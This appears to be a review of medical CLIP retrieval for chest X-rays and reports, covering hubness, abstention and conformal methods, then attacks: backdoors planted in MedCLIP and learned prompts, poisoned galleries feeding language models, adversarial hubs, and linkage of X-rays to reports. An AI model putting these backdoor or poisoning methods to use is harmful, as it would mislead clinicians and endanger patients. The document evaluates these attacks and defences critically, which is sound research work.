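Some items, called hubs, score well against queries that have little in common. Researchers find them by counting how often each item appears in the top K results over many queries. If a system retrieves five reports for each of 1,000 X-rays from a gallery of 1,000 reports, a report appears five times on average, so one that appears 200 times is a hub. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found a few hubs in every text-to-video retrieval system it examined, along with items that never appeared in the results.

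*NeighborRetr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in general CLIP. The images that CLIP retrieved most often were largely "bad hubs", meaning images that are not relevant to the queries that retrieve them.

A hub usually lies near the centre of the embedding space, where it is fairly close to everything. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract an item's average similarity to all queries from its similarity to the current one:

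$$\tilde s(x,y)=s(x,y)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s(x_i,y)$$

Suppose report A has a cosine similarity of 0.42 with a new X-ray and 0.40 with X-rays in general, while report B has 0.41 with the new X-ray and 0.25 in general. Ranking by cosine similarity puts A first, although A fits this patient hardly better than it fits any other. Subtracting each report's general score leaves 0.02 for A and 0.16 for B, so B moves ahead.

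Lin and colleagues use the corrected score during training. Other methods adjust the ranking at search time with a stored sample of queries, but Lin and colleagues warn that this sample may not resemble the queries the system later receives. This could happen if a hospital calibrated the correction on outpatients and then used it in intensive care.

In a radiology gallery, a short normal report could easily become a hub. Retrieving it for a healthy patient's X-ray would do no harm, but retrieving it for a patient with a small pneumothorax could hide the condition. None of these studies counted hubs in a medical gallery, but Wang and colleagues describe MedCLIP's embeddings as unevenly spread across directions, and hubs tend to form in such spaces.

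### Answering fewer queries to make fewer errors

If a confidence score is any good, a system can improve its error rate by abstaining when the score is low. Researchers test this with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of queries the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Here are invented results for ten X-rays, where "true" means that the top report describes the patient correctly:

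| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top report true? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

A system that answers everything is wrong for four of the ten. Different thresholds give:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
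| 0.60 | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the system sends half of the cases to a person without a suggestion and still gives one wrong report with a confidence of 0.84. If that report leaves out a tension pneumothorax, the lower error rate does not reflect how serious the mistake is, because the curve counts all errors equally.

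The area under this curve (AURC) is the error rate averaged over all coverage levels, about 0.19 here. If the confidences were random, it would be about 0.40, the overall error rate. The area depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all ten confidences would leave the curve unchanged but lower their average from 72% to 36%, even though 60% of the top reports are true. A good risk-coverage curve therefore doesn't show that the confidences are calibrated.

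### MedProbCLIP's distributions

In MedProbCLIP, Elallaf and colleagues replace each embedding with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For every dimension of an X-ray or report, the encoder produces a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². A large variance should indicate an ambiguous item. The distance between an image *v* and a text *t* is

$$d(v,t)=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{v,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2}{\sigma_{v,j}^2+\sigma_{t,j}^2}+\log\left(\sigma_{v,j}^2+\sigma_{t,j}^2\right)\right]$$

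The first term penalises a gap between the means, but less so when the variances are large. The logarithm stops the model from making every variance large. If the means differ by 0.4 in one dimension and the variances add up to only 0.01, the model assigns little uncertainty and the distance is 5.70. If the variances add up to 0.16, the distance falls to -0.42, its lowest value for this gap, and at a total of 1 it rises to 0.08. A further penalty keeps all the distributions close to a standard one.

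The model converts the distance *d* between an X-ray and a report to a match probability, 1/(1 + exp(*ad* - *b*)), with *a* and *b* learned in training. The training labels count only an X-ray's own report as a match. So even a perfectly calibrated probability would be the chance that a radiologist wrote this report about this X-ray. That chance can be tiny even when the report accurately describes the patient.

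Elallaf and colleagues also trained the model on two views of the chest and two sections of the report at a time. They compared it with three other models that had the same encoders and training data. Exact-pair Recall@1 on MIMIC-CXR, in percent, was:

| Model | Embedding | Views and report sections | Image to report | Report to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Point | Single | 14.28 | 14.22 |
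| PCME++ | Distribution | Single | 12.48 | 11.80 |
| CXR-CLIP | Point | Multiple | 17.14 | 16.86 |
| MedProbCLIP | Distribution | Multiple | 21.02 | 19.96 |

Models that used distributions had lower recall than those that didn't when trained on single views, but higher recall when trained on multiple views. The results therefore don't show that distributions improve retrieval in general. For 79% of X-rays, MedProbCLIP's first result was still a report other than the X-ray's own.

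In the selective-retrieval test, the models could decline queries when their confidence was low. MedProbCLIP had the lowest or second-lowest AURC at every list length, and its errors rose only gradually as it answered more queries. PCME++ did worst and made many confident errors, although it uses the same distance as MedProbCLIP. Elallaf and colleagues present the curves as evidence of better calibration, but they don't report calibration error, which would compare confidence with accuracy directly. The paper also doesn't define the confidence each model used to decide when to abstain.

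MedProbCLIP's lower AURC may come partly from its higher recall. If the confidence scores were random, the AURC for the first result would be about 0.79 for MedProbCLIP and 0.83 for CXR-CLIP. To show that MedProbCLIP's confidence scores are better, Elallaf and colleagues would have to compare how far each model's AURC falls below its own random value.

More seriously, exact-pair risk can reward a model for abstaining on the wrong patients. Normal reports are nearly identical, so a model whose confidence predicts exact matches well should abstain on a healthy patient's X-ray, even though almost any normal report would be correct. It should be more willing to answer for a patient with an unusual combination of devices, but in clinical use the gallery holds only other patients' reports, which are much less likely to include a good match for that patient.

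### Prototype confidence

Gowda, Jin and Wagner (2025), in *Prototype-Enhanced Confidence Modeling for Cross-Modal Medical Image-Report Retrieval*, estimate confidence from parts of the image and report. They divide each X-ray into 25 regions and each report into 25 groups of sentences. Adding one embedding for the whole item gives 26 "prototypes" on each side. The confidence is a weighted average of the similarities between corresponding prototypes:

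$$c=\frac{1}{26}\sum_{k=1}^{26} w_k\cos(z^{k}_{\text{image}},z^{k}_{\text{report}})$$

The system ranks reports by overall similarity, multiplies each score by *c*, and ranks them again. On MIMIC-CXR, it ranked the X-ray's own report first for 28.9% of queries, compared with 20.7% for CXR-CLIP. Adding re-ranking to the version with the other two components raised Recall@5 from 54.5% to 58.6%.

The pairing of prototypes is hard to justify. The formula compares region 1 of the X-ray with the first group of sentences, region 2 with the second, and so on, but radiologists don't describe the chest in the order of a 5 × 5 grid, and many reports have far fewer than 25 sentences. The loss term for the confidence *c* pushes it towards 1 for matching pairs but doesn't lower it for mismatched ones, so any difference in confidence between them has to come from the rest of the training.

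Gowda and colleagues use *c* only to reorder the results. The system never abstains, and they didn't check whether matches with low confidence were wrong more often. Their recall figures show that it ranks exact pairs better, but a system can do that without recognising queries it should decline.

### A refusal policy that refused nothing

Samanta's system for drafting impressions abstains when the similarity of the closest past case falls below a "predefined threshold". The paper doesn't give the threshold's value or explain how Samanta chose it, so another hospital couldn't reproduce the rule or judge whether it suits its own archive.

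On the internal evaluation set, the refusal rate was 0.000 and citation coverage was 0.867. A refusal rate of zero means only that every score in that set was above the system's threshold, though the paper presents both figures as strong safety metrics. The deployed version searches with the image alone. In Samanta's test of such searches, 37% of queries shared no positive label with any of the first five cases retrieved. If the evaluation set was similar, the system wrote drafts for many patients from cases without the right finding.

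Samanta also submitted a photograph that wasn't a chest X-ray, and the system rejected it. This check is useful for catching wrong uploads, but recognising that a chest X-ray has no comparable case in the gallery is much harder. The embeddings come from general CLIP, which may give any two chest X-rays a high similarity because they look alike as pictures. The average top score of 0.980 is consistent with this.

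Citation coverage doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the refusal policy improves safety. To show that, radiologists would have to grade drafts above and below several thresholds and find fewer serious errors in the drafts above them.

### When the right report is missing

In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between the best and second-best scores did no better than guessing at showing whether the correct report was in the gallery. This gap is a natural alternative to the top score because a clear winner seems more trustworthy than a near tie. The researchers removed the true report for a random quarter or half of the X-rays and compared the gaps with those for the remaining X-rays. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUC was between 49.86% and 50.17%, where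 50% is chance.

Choosing only the most confident matches helped little. For Google's MedSigLIP on one collection, 20% of the 100 X-rays with the largest gaps had no true report in the gallery, compared with 25% of all X-rays. When half of all X-rays had no true report, 46% of the 100 with the largest gaps had none.

This is largely because the gap depends only on the top two scores, so removing the true report changes it only if that report ranked first or second. Even with the candidates limited to patients of the same sex and similar age, X-rayed in the same projection, MedSigLIP ranked the true report first for only 5.9% of these X-rays. If the true report ranked second, removing it widens the gap and makes the wrong match look more convincing. When the true report was present, however, a correct link was much more likely if the gap was large, which matters for privacy.

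The result means that a clear winner in a clinical search doesn't prove that the gallery contains the right report. It doesn't show that the gap fails to detect clinically wrong matches, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues counted only the patient's own report as correct. A search they counted as a failure might have returned an equivalent report about someone else, which is the best match a search for a new patient can find.

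Equivalent reports also make the gap between the top two scores harder to interpret. If the gallery contains 50 accurate descriptions of a patient's X-ray, the best two will probably score almost the same, so the gap will be small even though both matches are good. A system that abstains when the gap is small would therefore return no report for many of the patients it could serve best.

A clinical version of the experiment would take X-rays with a known pneumothorax, remove every report that affirms one, and check whether the system's confidence falls. Researchers could repeat this for other findings and for their side and size, using a severity-weighted measure to decide which remaining reports are acceptable.

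### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction offers more than an informal confidence score. Instead of a fixed number of results, the system returns a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* (2024) describes the basic method for search. Developers collect *n* calibration queries with known correct items and record the score of each correct item. For an error rate *α*, they sort these scores from high to low and use the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 - *α*)⌉ as the threshold. With 99 queries and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th-highest score. For a new query *q* with correct item *d*, the set *C* of all items at or above the threshold satisfies

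$$P\big(d\in C(q)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets can be very long. MedProbCLIP ranked the X-ray's own report in the first ten results for 58.9% of queries and in the first 100 for 92.4%. A fixed-length list would therefore need between 10 and 100 reports per patient to guarantee including that report 90% of the time, and few radiologists would read that many.

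The conformal method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. A new scanner or a sicker group of patients can violate this assumption. The guarantee also requires the gallery to contain a correct item, since no threshold can retrieve a report that isn't there. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) found that its sets stayed calibrated when exchangeability held and the search had found relevant evidence. How accurately the system then judged whether the evidence supported a claim still depended on the quality of its scoring model.

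*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that coverage is also an average over patients. If 80% of patients are healthy, and the sets contain a correct report 95% of the time for healthy patients but only 70% of the time for sick ones, overall coverage is still 90%. Separate thresholds for each group can correct this, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

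Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) stress in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* that large calibration sets are often infeasible in medicine. The coverage guarantee holds for small sets, but only on average over the calibration sets a hospital might draw. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, about one hospital in 14 would have a true coverage below 80%.

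Cai and colleagues address this with a second limit, *δ*, on the probability that the miss rate exceeds *α*. Their system estimates how uncertain each query is, returns more images for uncertain ones, and scales the list lengths to meet both limits. They tested it on image-to-image search, including the chest X-ray collection ChestX-Det. Adding the second limit takes more calibration data. For a 10% miss rate and a 1% chance of exceeding it, the usual form of their bound requires at least 231 calibration queries, even if none of them fails. *CONFLARE* (2024) applies conformal prediction to text retrieval for medical question answering. Neither study tested using an X-ray to retrieve reports.

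Long sets can also be a warning. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) uses the size of the set to decide when to ask the user a clarifying question. For the query "effusion", a radiology system could ask which side and what size, which would be more helpful than refusing to search.

*CONRep* shows how much these methods depend on the underlying model. Elyassirad and colleagues used conformal prediction to divide BiomedCLIP's answers about ten findings into certain and uncertain ones. At a 5% error rate, the AUC for effusion was 0.90 among certain cases and 0.74 among uncertain ones, but the method labelled only 32% of cases certain. For atelectasis, BiomedCLIP performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.50 among certain cases and 0.53 among uncertain ones. At a 10% error rate, the method labelled 86% of the fracture answers certain, with an AUC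 of 0.58.

Calibration also requires a definition of a correct answer. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, using ten generated reports for each of 97 X-ray studies. Radiologists judged whether each report was clinically acceptable. A common automatic criterion, agreement on the findings that the CheXbert program extracts, did not correlate positively with their judgements (-0.13). GREEN, another automatic metric, had a correlation of 0.70.

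Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated two conformal methods with the CheXbert criterion, aiming for sets with at least one acceptable report in 70% of studies. By the radiologists' standard, one method reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained almost all ten reports. The other method's sets contained about five reports and reached 67% to 68%. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, so calibrating a retrieval system on archived reports could cause it to accept some that are wrong.

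Even a valid guarantee of this kind means only that at least one report in the set is acceptable. A radiologist who receives five reports, four of which may be wrong, still has to work out from the X-ray which one to use.

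## What can an attacker do with the model or the archive?

An attacker can make a medical CLIP model misread X-rays that carry a hidden mark, plant false reports for a search to return, or match some de-identified X-rays to their reports. Researchers have demonstrated each of these attacks on public data, but not in a working hospital. An attacker must already have some access for each, and in several cases could use that access to do more harm by simpler means.

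An attacker can upload an altered copy of a model to the public repositories where hospitals and researchers often download weights. An attacker could also add false items to the archive, because it takes in new items over time and the search treats them all as genuine. The embeddings contain enough detail to connect an image with its report, so a hospital that shares X-rays but withholds the reports may reveal more than it intends.

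### Tampered models

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker builds into a model. The model behaves normally unless an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary testing misses the fault because the test images don't contain the trigger.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into MedCLIP in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. Their attacker downloads the released model, fine-tunes it on marked images with wrong labels, and uploads the result for others to use. The attacker also adds a training objective that moves the embeddings of marked images away from their original positions and keeps those of clean images in place.

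The abstract reports a 99% success rate with 0.05% misaligned data, but the results section gives the amount as 0.5% and the conclusion gives it as 5%. An appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, which would be 5% to 20%, so the abstract may have written a proportion of 0.05 as 0.05%. For the attack that used a small white square on COVID X-rays, the appendix gives a proportion of 0.2, or one altered image in five.

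The success rate also depended on the trigger and the images. Jin and colleagues tested a small square and a faint change spread across the whole image, each with two image encoders. The share of marked images that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class was:

| Test images | Trigger | Wrong labels only | Wrong labels and altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | Small square | 98% and 98% | 99% and 99% |
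| COVID | Whole image | 91% and 100% | 99% and 100% |
| Pneumonia | Small square | 51% and 34% | 63% and 47% |
| Pneumonia | Whole image | 92% and 100% | 99% and 100% |

Both tasks have only two classes, so the square had little clear effect on the pneumonia images. Most of the other attacks needed only wrong labels, but altering the training helped hide one of them. With the whole-image trigger and one of the encoders, accuracy on clean COVID images was 64% after training on wrong labels alone and 77% when the attacker also altered the training. A hospital would be more likely to notice the lower figure.

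MedCLIP's unpaired training can spread a wrong label because it compares each image's labels with those of every text in the batch. Suppose a batch contains 16 sentences about pneumonia and 16 about normal lungs, and someone has labelled a pneumonia X-ray as normal. Under MedCLIP's printed formula, the 16 sentences about normal lungs together receive 73% of that image's training target. Ordinary paired training would pull an X-ray with the wrong report towards that report only.

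The experiments don't show how much this matters. Jin and colleagues found that the attack worked poorly with one image per batch and almost fully with four, which they take as support for their explanation. But with one image and one text per batch, the softmax probability is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the model learns nothing from correct or wrong labels. They also didn't train a paired model on the same wrong labels for comparison.

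The defences they tried did little:

- Distorting images before classification lowered the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 98.1%.
- A detector trained to recognise tampered models was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- PatchGuard, which masks suspicious regions, could guarantee correct answers for only 8.5% of images. It also reduced accuracy on clean images to 36.9%.

All these figures concern classification. In the test closest to retrieval, Jin and colleagues altered the training but used no wrong labels. Accuracy on a ten-class MIMIC-CXR test stayed at about 54% for clean images but fell to 21% for images with the square and 13% with the whole-image trigger. Since this attack works by moving image embeddings, searching with an X-ray containing either trigger would probably return unsuitable reports too.

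To attack a hospital, the attacker would need the staff to install the tampered copy and would then have to get the trigger into a patient's X-ray. The installation is plausible if a developer picks up a fine-tuned model from an unknown source. Inserting the trigger requires access to images between the scanner and the search system, and a person with that access could alter the X-ray to mislead the radiologist directly. Downloading weights from the original developers and verifying the files would keep out the tampered copy, but would not prevent an attack on the developers' own data.

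A backdoor can also arise by accident. Jin and colleagues point out that many medical images already contain marks that resemble triggers, and that medical labels are often wrong. If X-rays from one ward carry a certain text marker and tend to have the same wrong label in the fine-tuning data, ordinary X-rays from that ward could trigger the backdoor.

Backdoors can also enter through learned prompts, which are short sequences of numbers that developers train and place before a class name, leaving the encoders unchanged. These prompts are small and easy to share. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes such a prompt or trains one for a customer. They tested four models, including MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, and found that a prompt with a backdoor made for one model could also work on another. How well it transferred depended on the dataset and on the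 model it was made for.

Their defence trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images and makes it differ from the suspect one. It weakened the attack more consistently than blurring, compressing or otherwise processing the images, and largely preserved accuracy on clean images. A hospital with such a set could also discard the suspect prompt and train its own. The attack doesn't affect searches that use ordinary typed phrases, because they don't use a learned prompt.

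### Poisoned galleries

An attacker can poison a gallery without changing the model. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested systems that find the stored image most similar to a new one and give that stored image's text to a language model. Their attacker doesn't know what users will search for and can't access the language model's parameters. But the attacker can add items to the gallery, has a sample of similar images, and can either inspect the image encoder or query it many times.

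Yang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get the sample by using the system, but they also assume that the attacker can't see what the system retrieves. Both can be true only if the attacker can learn enough about the gallery from the system's answers.

Researchers added 40 poisoned items to each gallery, less than 1% of its contents. Each item paired a slightly altered image, designed to rank highly for many queries, with a plausible but misleading text. The text might make a finding sound milder, replace a disease with one that looks similar, or recommend a later follow-up. When general CLIP searched the Open-I gallery, a poisoned item ranked first for 32.6% of queries and appeared in the top five for 75.9%.

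The effect on the final answers was smaller. Yang and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0. Converted back to ordinary accuracy, the results for yes-or-no questions with the SigLIP retriever were:

| Language model | Images | No retrieval | Clean gallery | Poisoned gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Open-I | 83.7% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | MIMIC-CXR | 62.0% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
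| GPT-5 | Open-I | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | MIMIC-CXR | 80.7% | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Open-I | 84.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Open-I | 50% or less | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MIMIC-CXR | 50% or less | 73.3% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-Med | Open-I | 57.3% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-CXR | 83.0% | 84.4% | 79.5% |

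GPT-5 lost less than half a percentage point on Open-I. In nine of the ten rows, the model did better with the poisoned gallery than with no retrieval. The exception was LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR, which had gained little from retrieval in the first place.

Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all models and tasks in their main comparison, which used CLIP and BGE-VL as retrievers. The clean scores are averages over retrievers, so comparing them with a poisoned score for one retriever can mislead. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.1% on Open-I with CLIP and a poisoned gallery, higher than the clean average of 86.3%.

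These averages include many queries for which the search returned only genuine items. Among MIMIC-CXR queries that retrieved a poisoned item, GPT-5 answered 75.0% correctly, compared with 80.7% when it answered all queries without retrieval. Some of that gap could be because these queries were harder. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions may also understate the harm. If a false report changes a "massive" effusion to a "moderate" one, the model can still answer correctly that there is an effusion, but a doctor may delay treatment.

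All three retrievers (CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL) are general-purpose models. A medical CLIP model might separate diseases well enough to resist some of these items, but the weights of such models are often public, which would help an attacker design images for them. Yang and colleagues didn't test MedCLIP or BiomedCLIP, so their figures can't be applied directly to either.

None of the seven automatic filters tested on Open-I stopped the attack. Discarding results with unusually high scores reduced the share of queries with a poisoned item in first place from 32.6% to 25.2%. Discarding items whose image and text embeddings disagree reduced the share with a poisoned item in the top five from 75.9% to 57.9%. The filters mostly flag unusual items, and the attack makes its items look typical.

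Two doctoral students in medicine also could not reliably find the false texts among 200 medical texts. Their average F1 was 0.09 when two texts were false and 0.49 when 20 were. But they were judging only the texts, and a radiologist who can compare a report with its X-ray should do better, at least for visible findings.

The simplest check may be to compare each gallery item with the original study in the hospital's records, which none of the filters does. The comparison would catch altered images and reports unless the attacker had also changed the records. It wouldn't work for a gallery built from outside sources.

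Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested a gallery that accepts outside contributions. Their system, MedThreatRAG, adds false texts, synthetic X-rays, and pairs in which the image and text contradict each other. In a combined attack labelled "mixed++ 35%", the F1 score of LLaVA-Med 1.5 on Open-I fell from 58.00 to 47.08. False texts alone lowered it to 53.73. With manipulated images alone, it rose slightly, to 59.10. The retrievers were again general models, CLIP and OpenCLIP. If 35% is the share of items poisoned, the attack would be much harder to hide than one that poisons less than 1%.

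For a hospital that builds its gallery from its own signed reports, the least realistic assumption is that outsiders can add items. An attacker would need a staff account or control of the software that copies reports into the gallery. Someone who can edit medical records could harm a patient more reliably by changing that patient's actual report. However, a false gallery item could affect many later patients, and staff would have no routine reason to open it. The risk is greater when several hospitals pool their archives, because a weakness at one then affects the rest.

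### Manipulated hubs

An attacker can also create hubs, the items that match many unrelated queries. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, a single manipulated image ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 text queries in ImageBind, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub. On average, the manipulated images were closer to text queries than ordinary images are to their own captions, so the hub typically scored higher than the correct image.

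Image-to-image search was less vulnerable than text-to-image search. In a gallery of 200 bird photographs, the manipulated image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 87.7%. This is probably because image embeddings are already fairly similar to one another, which makes it harder for one image to stand out. Searching for X-rays with typed phrases may therefore be more vulnerable than searching with an X-ray, but the experiments used no medical images or medical encoders.

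One defence, query-bank normalisation, lowers the scores of items that match too many queries in a stored sample. It reduced the share of queries for which the universal hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. But hubs aimed at a narrow group of related queries still ranked first for 95.3% of those queries, down from 100%. In radiology, such a hub might appear only in searches for pneumothorax, so counting how often each item appears across all searches could miss it.

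The attack is harder if the attacker doesn't know which encoder the hospital uses. Hubs made with other models ranked first for about 76% of queries in ImageBind and one version of OpenCLIP, but for 0.2% or less in two others. But many hospitals would probably choose one of a few public medical models, so the attacker could guess which one.

### Linking an X-ray to its report

A hospital may share de-identified X-rays for research and withhold the reports, which contain far more about each patient. An attacker who has obtained a collection of reports could use a medical CLIP model to match a given X-ray to its report, without tampering with the model or the archive. If the reports include names, a correct match identifies the patient. Even without names, the match connects the report to any other data released with the image.

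*Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, June 2026) first measured this risk. BioViL-T picked the right report out of 100 for 15.4% of MIMIC-CXR images, and out of 10,000 for about 0.5%, which is 50 times chance. The rate was still 34 times chance when all 10,000 reports had labels as close as possible to the patient's, so the model was matching more than the disease.

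The November version, *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, considers a more careful attacker, who narrows the candidates and then acts only on the clearest matches. For each X-ray, the attacker keeps the reports of patients with the same sex and five-year age band, and the same projection. The attacker then ranks the X-rays by the gap between their best and second-best similarity scores. For the *k* X-rays with the largest gaps, selective linkage precision is

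$$P(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S_k}c_i$$

where *S<sub>k</sub>* is that group of X-rays and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the top-ranked report is the true one and 0 otherwise. The measure assumes that the attacker already holds the reports and knows the sex, age and projection that go with each.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested eight models on three collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus (CheXpert with its reports) and ReXGradient-160K, which comes from 79 institutions. MedSigLIP linked the most reports:

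| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | ReXGradient-160K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before filtering | 38,686 | 31,631 | 24,587 |
| Recall@1 before filtering | 0.29% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Median number of reports after filtering | 862 | 1,203 | 327 |
| Recall@1 after filtering | 3.40% | 2.22% | 5.94% |
| Precision for the 1,000 clearest matches | 14.94% | 6.42% | 28.74% |
| Precision for the 100 clearest matches | 35.38% | 9.48% | 67.68% |

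Linkage is a greater risk than whole-pool Recall@1 alone would indicate. Recall@1 was no higher than 0.40% for any model and collection, but after filtering, about two thirds of the 100 clearest matches on ReXGradient-160K were correct. This result required both filtering and selecting the clearest matches. Without filtering, only 0.90% of the 1,000 clearest matches were correct.

The attacker would still link few patients. The 100 clearest matches came from more than 25,000 X-rays, and a third of those matches were wrong, but the attacker could not tell which. A large gap also doesn't show that the true report is in the collection. However, a low overall rate does not protect the patients whose reports were correctly linked.

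The 67.68% precision also depends on the attacker searching only the test reports, a small collection that contains every true report. Searching all of ReXGradient-160K's reports lowered precision to 37.23%, and the same change on MIMIC-CXR lowered it from 35.38% to 14.38%. When half of the true reports were missing, precision on ReXGradient-160K was 38.52%.

Errors in the patient details lowered precision by a surprising amount. With a 5% error rate for each of the three details, about 14% of X-rays have at least one error, yet precision fell to 41.26%. One possible reason is that an error sometimes points to a rare category with few reports, where a large gap can easily arise by chance.

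Extra details help the attacker much more. When the filter included the year of the X-ray, 99.05% of the 100 clearest matches were correct. Much of this accuracy came from the details themselves, since an attacker with no model would have been right 55.90% of the time by guessing for the X-rays with the fewest remaining reports.

On ReXGradient-160K, correct links were more likely when the report named a side of the body or a device, or listed more abnormal findings. Some sicker patients are therefore at greater risk from linkage than healthy patients with standard normal reports.

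MedCLIP was not among the eight models, but it would probably link few reports because its exact-pair recall was close to chance. A model that ranks clinically equivalent reports equally would be useful for search but less useful for linkage. Developers who train for higher exact-pair recall improve the ability needed for linkage.

### Does differentially private training prevent linkage?

The June version reported a promising defence, differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. If *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ in one record, a training method *M* must satisfy

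$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set *S* of possible models. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on a training update and adding random noise.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied this method to BioViL-T's projection heads, the small final layers that bring image and text embeddings into the same space. In June they reported that it cut Recall@1 among 10,000 MIMIC-CXR reports by 61.8%. The average AUC for recognising findings from the image embeddings fell only slightly, from 79.63% to 79.43%.

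The November version did not confirm this benefit. None of the ways of fine-tuning the heads that it tested brought linkage below that of the public BioViL-T model. Precision for the 100 clearest matches, after filtering, was:

| Version of BioViL-T | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | ReXGradient-160K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 22.18% | 2.01% | 24.10% |
| Heads trained with differential privacy | 46.66% | 13.82% | 42.16% |
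| Heads trained without it | 62.89% | 24.45% | 52.16% |
| New heads trained by an attacker | 81.87% | 34.35% | 68.80% |

Private training produced less linkage than ordinary training but far more than no fine-tuning. This is plausible because fine-tuning teaches the heads to match images with their own reports. The improvement over ordinary training may not come from the added noise, because the researchers kept the version with the lowest linkage in validation for the private run and the version with the highest for the ordinary run.

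The two versions of the paper use different measures and privacy settings (ε was 0.34 in June and 1.99 in November), so comparing them doesn't show exactly why the benefit disappeared. The current result, from November, gives hospitals no reason to rely on this defence.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about whether a record was in its training data, but linkage can affect even a patient whose records the model never used. The November guarantee also covered only single images. One patient had 124 images, and extending the guarantee to all of them gives an ε of about 247, which offers no meaningful protection.

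The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for any defence that changes only the heads. An attacker can ignore the protected heads and train new ones on the public encoders, using public image-report pairs. Applying separate random rotations to the image and text embeddings reduced linkage to between 0% and 7.90%, but it also destroyed the connection between images and text that the search needs.

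Changing the reports involves a similar trade-off. For the 1,000 clearest MedSigLIP matches on ReXGradient-160K, replacing each report with a template built from its 14 labels lowered precision from 28.74% to 1.99%, but the template leaves out side, size, devices and comparisons with earlier X-rays. When a language model instead rewrote the reports in a standard style, it removed most of the comparisons, but precision was 34.72%, no lower than for the originals. This suggests that the clinical findings themselves identify many of the reports.

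Linkage is most realistic after a data breach, or when a company or research partner can see both the released images and a separate store of reports. Hospital staff with access to both would rarely need a model, because the records already connect each image to its report. The image-report pairs in MIMIC-CXR and the other two collections are openly published, so linking them reveals nothing new. For a new release, a hospital can reduce the risk by withholding details such as the exact year. Before running any model, it can also count how many reports share each combination of the remaining details. If only one report matches, an attacker with accurate details and a complete collection of reports can identify it without the X-ray.

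## What tests and safeguards have been proposed for clinical use?

A hospital that wants to use medical CLIP retrieval first has to decide what the search is for, because the same software can be a library tool or a regulated medical device depending on its purpose. US and EU device law covers most searches that could affect a patient's diagnosis, and England also expects a written safety case. These rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Hospitals rely more on professional advice for their own trials and monitoring, and they have little guidance beyond researchers' proposals for maintaining the gallery of images and reports.

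### What the search is for

| Use | Who acts on a wrong result | US device law | EU device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding teaching cases | A trainee, with later patients | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Building a research cohort | A researcher | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Second opinion on a new X-ray | The doctor treating that patient | Device | Device |
| Drafting the report | The radiologist who signs it, then everyone who reads it | Device | Device |

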